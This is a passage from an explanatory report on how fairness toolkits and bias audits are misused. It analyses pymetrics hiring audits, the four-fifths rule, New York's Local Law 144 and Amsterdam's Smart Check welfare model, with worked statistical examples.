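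Running every metric leaves the user with conflicting results. The college's original model passed equal opportunity and predictive parity but failed statistical parity and equalized odds. Someone who doesn't know what the four criteria mean has no reason to take the failures more seriously than the passes, and may report whichever results seem clearest. Deng and colleagues describe the practitioners in the 30-person study as trying to "falsely justify" their models, but the study reports arbitrary choices rather than an intention to deceive. People can also deliberately select metrics to pass an audit, and a reader who sees only the final report can't tell arbitrary choices from deliberate ones.

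The fourth mistake is to trust the package's defaults. One participant told Balayn and colleagues that "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it." But a correctly implemented technique can still rest on a wrong assumption. The correction in the Ontario study treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. It worked as specified, and it took advisers' help away from struggling international students. Mim also found tools that offer mitigation without detecting bias, so a user who relied on one alone wouldn't learn whether the correction had helped. Toolkit developers do publish warnings, but Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners don't always seem to take notice of the ones in Fairlearn.

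The last mistake is to consider only the harms that the software can measure. A toolkit can compare how often the hospital's model misses Black and white patients who will return, but it can't determine whether the hospital should be predicting readmissions to save money, or what the hospital will do to the patients the model flags. Among the participants with more experience of fairness, 55% voiced concerns about toolkits, including that toolkits might narrow people's thinking to what the metrics measure.

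The evidence for that worry is thin. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made practitioners think more or less about harms beyond unfair outputs, though their study of 30 people could easily have missed a small effect. One participant saw the long list of methods as an advantage because it makes people realise that no fixed series of steps produces a fair model.

Practitioners in several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues said that fairness toolkits mainly help evaluate a model's predictions and offer little support for exploring data or choosing features. Users who examine only what the toolkit covers therefore start after their team has chosen the label, and they treat the remaining work as a technical problem. In the healthcare case described earlier, the serious error was choosing cost as the label.

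### Feeling sure and being right

Organisations increasingly want people who aren't data scientists to take part in fairness checks, since a recruiter may know better than an engineer which differences matter. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether such people understand what a dashboard shows them. They designed the dashboard with human resources (HR) experts and tried it on 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers recruited online.

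The dashboard displayed the results of an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers had generated 10,000 artificial candidates with biases by age, gender and language fluency built in, so they knew what there was to find. For each group, participants saw four metrics:

- the group's rate of suggestions compared with the average
- its impact ratio
- how often similar candidates got the same result
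- how often the result would change if a candidate's sensitive attribute were different

A single "fairness score" combined the four, using weights that the participant could change.

After a tutorial of about nine minutes, participants did three tasks. They picked an attribute and named the worst-off group, set the weights to reflect their own idea of fairness, and looked for another attribute that might have contributed to the bias. They took the same test of understanding before and after the tasks, and at the end rated how well they thought they understood the tool.

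In the first task, 42 of the 70 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Those who spent longer were more likely to succeed, but those who scored higher on the test were not. The dashboard shows which group has the lowest score, so a person can point to it without knowing what the score means. The extra time itself may not have helped, since careful people probably both take longer and make fewer mistakes.

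The median test score was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them. Since everyone took the same test twice and there was no control group, the small gain may reflect practice. Participants' opinion of their own understanding was only weakly related to their score, with a correlation of 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their opinion depended more on how familiar the material was:

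| Prior familiarity with | Correlation with felt understanding | Correlation with tested understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |

All three correlations with felt understanding are statistically significant, but in the last column only the one for graphs is. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that familiarity raises people's confidence but not their comprehension, and that "experts" may be the users most at risk of unwarranted confidence.

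This conclusion is a little too strong. With 70 participants, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one of about 0.4. Questions involving the dashboard's combined score also carried 72% of the marks and questions about the metrics' definitions only 16%, so someone who knew statistical parity well but not this dashboard could still do badly. The participants weren't data scientists, and their answers had no consequences. The study does show that a user's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether they have understood a fairness tool. HR employees did no better than job seekers on any of the main measures.

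Specialists can also interpret these metrics backwards. Verheyden and colleagues give an example of a misconception in which someone might take a high impact ratio as a sign of fairness, when they say it is a sign of unfairness. But by their own definition, a high ratio means nearly equal rates of suggestions, so that person would be right on that metric.

### Deadlines, and nobody in charge

Training alone wouldn't prevent misuse, because practitioners who know how to avoid it often can't act on that knowledge. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. In *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Engineering*, a survey of 117 practitioners, respondents considered fairness less important than accuracy and security.

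Time is the most obvious constraint. The product team usually sets the schedule, and practitioners in several studies said this left them time for only a superficial check. Managers often resist requests for more time if the work would cost money or delay a launch. In finance, HR and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws apply, organisations often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign people with the skills to do it. Start-ups have the least time and money to spare, since they may be struggling to survive.

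Responsibility for fairness is also often unclear. Very few of the 30 practitioners interviewed by Balayn and colleagues could identify a clear division of responsibility at work. Some thought data scientists should identify harms because they know the system best. Others assigned the task to senior managers, whoever had requested the model, or an ethics committee. Many of those who admitted they lacked the knowledge to deal with harms said they therefore did not try.

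Practitioners who find a problem seldom have the power to stop a launch. Participants often said that they could make harms visible but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to use it. That person may get little help in judging the evidence. Deng and colleagues report that engineers often have no training in explaining fairness audit results to managers and compliance staff.

Concern for a company's reputation can also affect the choice of method. One practitioner told Balayn and colleagues that a company would struggle to admit publicly that it reverses some of its model's outputs, because people would see this as adding bias. Such a company might prefer a correction during training, which is harder for outsiders to notice, even if changing the outputs would be better for the people affected.

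One engineer can run a toolkit's metrics in an afternoon without asking anyone's permission. To question the label or the purpose of the model, the same engineer would need more time, help from other departments and a manager willing to hear that the project should change. Under a deadline, the engineer runs the metrics and leaves the label and purpose unquestioned, even if everyone involved knows that questioning them matters more.

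Most of this evidence is practitioners' own account, and they have an obvious motive to blame their employers rather than themselves. The interviews by Balayn and colleagues provide a partial check, because the hospital tasks involved no real manager or launch date. Even so, 12 of the 30 participants accepted the toolkit's metrics uncritically. Pressure at work can't explain that, so lack of knowledge alone is enough to cause misuse. If a company gave its staff more time but no training, they would probably write longer reports with the same mistakes.

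### Is a careless check better than none?

Before they had a toolkit, the ten beginners mostly didn't consider fairness at all. For many teams, the realistic alternative to a superficial check is no check, and this is the best argument for the toolkits. Practitioners in the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues praised the toolkits for saving them from writing everything from scratch. One of the ten beginners could imagine a quick check turning up "something there I didn't think of", which would then need exploring.

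Teams also have to keep checking their models for fairness. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that practitioners' intention to adopt a toolkit depends mainly on how well they expect it to reduce bias, while habit influences both intention and actual use. Deng and colleagues report that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where their organisation supports them in learning the tools. Habit makes teams more likely to keep running checks when they are busy, but it also makes it easier to reuse the same metrics on a new model where they don't apply.

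The harm a careless user can do depends on which part of the toolkit they use. A beginner who only measures gaps between groups may find a real problem, and a misleading passing result changes little for a team that would otherwise have checked nothing. A beginner who applies a mitigation method changes who gets a loan or a hospital's help, and can't tell from an arbitrarily chosen metric whether those people are better off. Yet most toolkits include both measurement and mitigation, and a user can go from one to the other with a few lines of code.

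## How can a system with unequal results pass a fairness audit?

The hiring-software company pymetrics was unusually open about fairness. Applicants play its online games, which measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. A model built for each job then recommends those who play like the employer's successful staff. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) claimed to correct all its algorithms to comply with US employment rules. The company also released its testing code as an open-source toolkit, audit-AI, and let outside researchers inspect its models.

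*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 4.2 million applications that these models screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

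The researchers then checked each position separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.62% failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.32% failed it for Asian applicants. Many of these positions were popular, and they received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most-recommended group for the same job, they would have recommended about 40,800 more applications from these two groups.

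### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 90 of 250 (36%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse job | 435 of 750 (58%) | 435 of 750 (58%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 585 of 1,000 (58.5%) | 0.90 |

The warehouse model treats the groups alike and handles three times as many applications as the finance model, so the gap in the combined results is smaller than the gap for the finance job. An auditor who sees only the last row will approve both models, even though a quarter of the Black applicants applied for the finance job, where the model fails the test.

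Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives a different example, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, and the two gaps cancel out. That can happen, but it probably explains little here, and dilution is more likely, because only four positions clearly failed the rule for white applicants.

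Combining results within a single job category can also hide gaps. For computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, which narrowly passes, yet 16.7% of those positions failed when tested individually. US guidelines apply the rule to each job, which makes sense because a fair model for warehouse jobs doesn't help an applicant who is turned down for a finance job.

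### Ruling out chance

A ratio below 0.8 can arise by luck, especially when few people apply. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as failing only if the gap was also statistically significant. The test divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If z is at least 1.96 in either direction, chance alone would produce a gap that large no more than about 5% of the time. In the finance job above, z is 5.4. With the same rates but only 25 applicants from each group, z would be 1.7, and the position wouldn't count.

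The team had enough data to test 772 positions for gaps affecting Black applicants. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 39 false alarms even if every model were fair. To allow for this, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to be due to chance, and gives each a threshold of 5% × (its rank / the number of tests). The last result whose probability is no higher than its threshold counts as significant, along with every result ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions flagged this way should be false alarms.

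The correction reduced the number of failing positions from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 75 to 47 for Asian applicants. The percentages given earlier already include this correction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Missing data is a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, which is partly why the team could test fewer than half of the positions for gaps affecting Black applicants. The researchers expect they undercounted the people affected, which is reasonable for the totals. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

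The study doesn't show that the models broke the law. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so US rules may not apply to many of these jobs. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work. Stanford HAI claims in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers didn't compare them with human recruiters screening for the same jobs, or with the models pymetrics would have built without its fairness tests.

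### Why earlier audits were favourable

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes how Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected the company's code in the summer of 2020. The company funded the audit through a grant to their university, paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors confirmed that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to produce a biased model by feeding the software manipulated training data, but the checks caught every attempt.

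Before deployment, pymetrics tested each model on people, typically more than 10,000, who had already played the games and stated their race and sex. It chose them so that each race had an equal share. A model had to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 at two cut-offs. If it didn't, the company's data scientists looked for another combination of game results that predicted performance with a smaller gap between groups. If they found none, the company didn't deploy a model.

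The favourable audit and the later findings are compatible. People who apply to a particular bank or factory may differ from the general test group, so a model can pass on the test group but fail on the real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues didn't establish that this difference was the cause, but it fits what both teams found. By agreement with pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues didn't question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, or check the company's own testing of models after deployment.

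A later audit did use real applicants but pooled them. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022 and gives impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. The calculation left out 200,486 people whose sex and race were unknown. The auditor gave pymetrics an overall "PASS" but noted that it had not certified the model as free of bias.

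Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the new study. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that buyers of an audited product "tend to take that finding at face value". If an employer would otherwise have checked the results for its own applicants, the passing audit helped keep an unfair model in use. Nobody has measured how often that happened.

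Audits that compare groups can also miss people whom one vendor's models reject again and again. Applicants can play the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, and until then every employer's model uses the same results. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, more than if the decisions had been independent. When the researchers had the company run 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52, so these people weren't unsuited to every job. But in a simulation of more realistic job searches, an applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The impact ratio can't reveal this problem because a group's selection rate would be the same if each employer rejected different people.

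### From rule of thumb to definition

US federal agencies included the four-fifths rule in hiring guidelines in 1978 as a test for adverse impact, which occurs when a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

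A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 can prompt an investigation but doesn't decide the case. The employer can show that the test measures something the job requires, and the applicant can answer that an equally good test would have excluded fewer people. A toolkit can't verify either claim from selection rates.

The rule can also mislead about the size of a gap. If an employer has 10,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 50% of the first and 42% of the second, the ratio is 0.84, which passes. Yet the employer selected 800 fewer people from the second group, and the z-score for the difference is above 11. With small groups, one person can decide the result. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit of another Harver product, gives a ratio of 0.75 for men of two or more races, because the software recommended six out of eight. One more recommendation would have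 raised the ratio to 0.875.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, criticise researchers and toolkit developers for treating this rule of thumb as the legal definition of discrimination. AI Fairness 360, for example, has a metric called "disparate impact" that is only a ratio of selection rates. A developer who sees a value of 0.82 under that name could easily conclude that the model is lawful.

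A vendor can't lower a fixed threshold after seeing the results, which is an advantage over case-by-case judgement. But the vendor may still be able to choose the applicants, groups and cut-off score used to calculate the ratio.

### Choosing a result that passes

In *Fairness Hacking* (2024), Meding and Hagendorff define the term as deliberately searching for a test that makes an unfair model look fair. Someone can try different metrics until one gives a good result, or keep the metric and change which groups it compares. The practice resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes only the one with a significant result.

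Imagine an employer whose model scores 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Cut-off score | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 90 | 80 | 0.89 |

The employer interviews only people who score at least 80, so the relevant ratio is 0.40. It could get a passing result in several ways:

- It could test the model at a cut-off of 40 and report 0.89.
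- It could keep the real cut-off but compare rejections. The model rejects 80% of group A and 92% of group B, and 80/92 is 0.87.
- It could report the gap in percentage points. At the real cut-off this is 12 points, which looks better than the 20 points at a cut-off of 60, although group B's chances relative to group A's are worse.

The result also depends on which groups the audit compares. A model can pass when audited by race and by sex separately yet fail for women of one race, so a report limited to broad groups can leave out the widest gap. The employer could publish any of these figures without making a false statement.

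An audit can also use an unrepresentative cut-off without any intent to deceive. In the 2025 Harver audit, "recommended" meant a score at or above the 46th percentile of a reference population, and about 88% of the 282 applicants scored that high. When so many people pass, the ratio between large groups' pass rates is unlikely to fall below 0.8. Harver's customers can set their own cut-offs, and a customer that interviews only the top tenth could get a very different ratio. BABL AI disclosed the cut-off, and nothing suggests that Harver chose it to get a better result.

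People can also use a fairness metric to block a system that works. In *How Facebook Got Addicted to Spreading Misinformation*, the journalist Karen Hao (2021) described Fairness Flow, an internal Facebook toolkit for checking how well models work for different groups of users. A former researcher told Hao that Facebook's policy staff had blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it affected conservative users more than liberal ones. But the Fairness Flow team wrote in its documentation that a fair model should flag more posts from one side if that side posts more misinformation.

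Even a perfect model fails statistical parity when base rates differ, as they did among the college's applicants. If 6% of one group's posts and 2% of the other's contained misinformation, a detector that flagged 2% of each group's posts would miss at least two-thirds of the first group's misinformation. Hao's account of the blocked model relies on one former employee, and it suggests that the staff misused the idea of fairness, not that the toolkit gave a wrong result.

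### New York requires an audit but not a pass

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

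The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a low one. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Publicity may still discourage the use of unfair tools, but only if people can find the audits and trust the numbers.

Audit reports are hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has decided that it doesn't apply.

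The audits that Gerchick and colleagues found were often uninformative:

- An employer may publish an audit based on data pooled from a vendor's other customers, with little or none of its own.
- When real data are scarce, auditors may use test data instead. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool.
- For tools that produce scores, the law compares the shares of each group above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few applicants.
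- In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.

To show how much missing data could matter, the researchers took each group in turn and assumed that all the applicants with missing information belonged to it. On that assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. They acknowledge that the first assumption is extreme. In the 2023 pymetrics audit, it would allow the selection rate for Black applicants to be anywhere from 11% to 89%. The calculation shows that the published ratios are uncertain, but it's weak evidence that the tools fail.

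The city's guidance may encourage pooling. Bommasani and colleagues point out that its worked example appears to combine data from different positions and employers. A vendor that follows the example could publish a reassuring ratio that hides a gap in one job.

Enforcement has also been weak. According to DLA Piper, New York's State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law up to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department is enforcing laws more aggressively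 overall this year, which may or may not extend to hiring audits.

Even a weakly enforced law can change behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether. Whether applicants benefited depends on how those employers selected candidates without them.

### Other laws leave the metric open

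The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a passing score. This avoids making the four-fifths rule a universal standard, but it also gives companies more freedom to choose a favourable metric. The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them after the European Commission proposed a postponement to December 2027 at the latest.

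US federal agencies now give less attention to discrimination that shows up only in outcomes. According to the recruiting company Pin, an April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC to give such cases lower priority. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute by order, so applicants can still sue. HR Dive mentions a continuing discrimination case against the software vendor Workday. The change to US credit rules described earlier doesn't alter employment law. Some states are moving the other way, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for employers in California.

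An American employer that finds a gap can't just set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Brookings explains that US employment law also prohibits disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. The 1991 act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out some of the toolkits' corrections for US hiring tests, including Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that EU law also prohibits basing hiring decisions on protected attributes, which makes methods that don't use them more attractive.

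Pymetrics designed its approach for these restrictions, using race only when it tests a model. If a model fails for one job, the company can look for a different combination of game results that narrows the gap. But it has to recheck the new model on that job's real applicants, which it can do only if enough of them state their race.

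## Why did Amsterdam's corrected welfare model fail?

Many of the harms described so far involve someone who left a default unexamined, didn't understand a metric or wanted to pass an audit. Amsterdam's city government tried to avoid these problems. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It explained its choice of metric, measured and corrected bias, and ran a pilot. The city also disclosed its code to journalists and ran their tests on records it couldn't legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results.

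### A model for choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments can be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

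Missing an error can also hurt the applicant, because people who are overpaid have to repay the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review, refer fewer people to investigators and select them more accurately. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

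The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the designers also left out postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, explain that this type of model gives each feature a score and adds the scores up, so staff can see how much each one contributed. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for review. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government list of public algorithms, one employee then checked whether the application warranted investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

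The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as "investigation-worthy" or not. City staff admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The cases also covered only people whom someone had already found suspicious. More than 50% of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people the model was meant to screen.

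### The city's metric and what it leaves out

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells developers to compare false positives when an intervention punishes people, because those errors harm people who did nothing wrong. The city treated an investigation as a burden and chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It decided against comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, arguing that this measures the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

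The original model produced these figures for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but by the last measure it was worse for Dutch applicants, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

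The table also reveals the base rates. The second row counts wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group, and the third counts them as a share of those whose applications didn't warrant investigation. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the group whose applications were sound:

Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40%, so the base rate is about 60%

Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate is about 47%

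With base rates this far apart, Chouldechova's equation rules out equality on all measures at once. The base rates are close to the rate in the training data and far above 7%, which suggests that the table covers past investigations rather than ordinary applicants. They also depend on the judgement of the people who labelled those cases. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true base rates would be closer together and the model's bias larger than it appears.

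The city's metric is easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The city only has to check the people the model flags and know how many people are in each group. The false positive rate also requires knowing which of the unflagged applications were sound, and few unflagged applications get a thorough check.

But the metric divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in their group, rather than only by those with sound applications. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch one. Only 40% of the non-Dutch group had sound applications, so 34% of those people would still have been wrongly flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch people with sound applications. The city would have met its own standard, but a non-Dutch person who had made no mistake would still have been about a third more likely than a Dutch one to face an investigation.

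### How the city corrected the model

The city tried the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

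The team responded by reweighting the training data, the approach of Kamiran and Calders described earlier. It changed the influence of four kinds of past case:

1. Cases that warranted investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality.
2. They counted for more if the person had a Western one.
3. Cases that didn't warrant investigation counted for more if the person had a non-Western nationality.
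4. They counted for less if the person had a Western one.

To get a sense of the size of such weights, imagine 1,000 past cases from each group, with base rates of 60% and 47%. The usual formula would then give:

| | Warranted investigation | Didn't warrant it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western nationality | 600 cases, weight 0.89 | 400 cases, weight 1.16 |
| Western nationality | 470 cases, weight 1.14 | 530 cases, weight 0.88 |

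After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 53.5%. The model still doesn't use nationality as an input, so the weights can affect risk scores only through its 15 features. For example, if having several registered addresses is more common among non-Western applicants, that feature may now add less to the risk score of everyone with several addresses, whatever their nationality.

The correction worked on the city's metric. Western and non-Western applicants became almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and men remained at a disadvantage. The gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

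Full-time parents with sound applications were already more likely to be flagged than others with sound applications, and this difference also grew after the reweighting. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children. Lighthouse found the problem by requesting the figures for parents.

### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

As explained earlier, it can be possible to narrow one gap without widening another, even when base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to argue that reducing the gap in false positive rates in such cases will "invariably" increase the gap in how often flags are wrong, in selection rates, or in both.

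The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose it had cancelled a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 29.3% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

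The first three gaps shrink and the last stays the same. This would be a poor policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and misses a third of the non-Dutch cases that the model had correctly found. But it shows that narrowing one gap didn't mathematically require widening another. A more accurate model could have narrowed all four.

The harm to parents wasn't inevitable either. In tests by Chen, Sarro and colleagues, reweighting for one attribute rarely widened the gap for another by much. If the city had checked how reweighting affected parents, it could have looked for a correction that didn't hurt them.

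### The bias came back in the other direction

Before the pilot, Smart Check looked better than the caseworkers. Internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy, and the city said in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations went up instead of down. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

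The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its research website. According to the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives conflicts with Lighthouse's findings. If investigations rose and the share that proved justified hardly changed, as Lighthouse found, more people must have been wrongly investigated.

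Lighthouse and Pulitzer Center may be using different comparisons. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which would leave only earlier applicants to compare it with. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse's figures have weaknesses too, because the city ran the tests and couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But they come from counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied, so they are more informative than a one-line summary of an evaluation.

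### Threshold, population, labels or chance?

Investigations probably rose because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were positive, which made its scores too high for a population in which few are. Suppose that 7% of new applications warrant investigation and that the features distinguish them as well as they did in the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. For the new population, we multiply those odds by 7/93, which gives about 0.1. The model would then flag applications with only a 9% chance of warranting investigation. Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low and says that the city could easily have raised it. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but the model would have missed more errors.

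Neither the threshold nor the lower base rate explains why the bias changed direction. If the corrected model had wrongly flagged equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch people in the past cases, where the base rates were 47% and 60%, its false positive rate would have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch people. If base rates then fell to 7% in both groups and the error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants.

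The applicants could have differed from the past cases in other ways. The past cases weren't a random sample, because caseworkers had picked those people out for investigation. The link between assets and errors, for example, may be different among ordinary applicants. The reweighting was fitted to patterns in the old cases, so it could plausibly have overcorrected for new applicants, though nobody has tested this.

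Unreliable labels could also have contributed. When staff re-examined applications in the earlier trial, they knew their judgements wouldn't affect the applicants, whereas in the pilot their judgements had consequences. If this made staff more willing to clear women or Dutch applicants, the model would appear to have wrongly flagged more people in those groups, even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

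Chance could explain the returning bias reported in headlines. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men and 14.6% of the women, which is 22% more. The z-score for that difference is about 1.6, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With groups of this size, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

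So the evidence that the correction failed is weaker than the evidence that the model created too many investigations. But that doesn't mean the model was fair. The city would have needed about 5,200 applicants, more than three times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in this example.

### Should the city have kept trying?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, perhaps enough to settle the question. But the extension would have exposed thousands more people to a model that might discriminate against them. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the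 consulting firm Deloitte.

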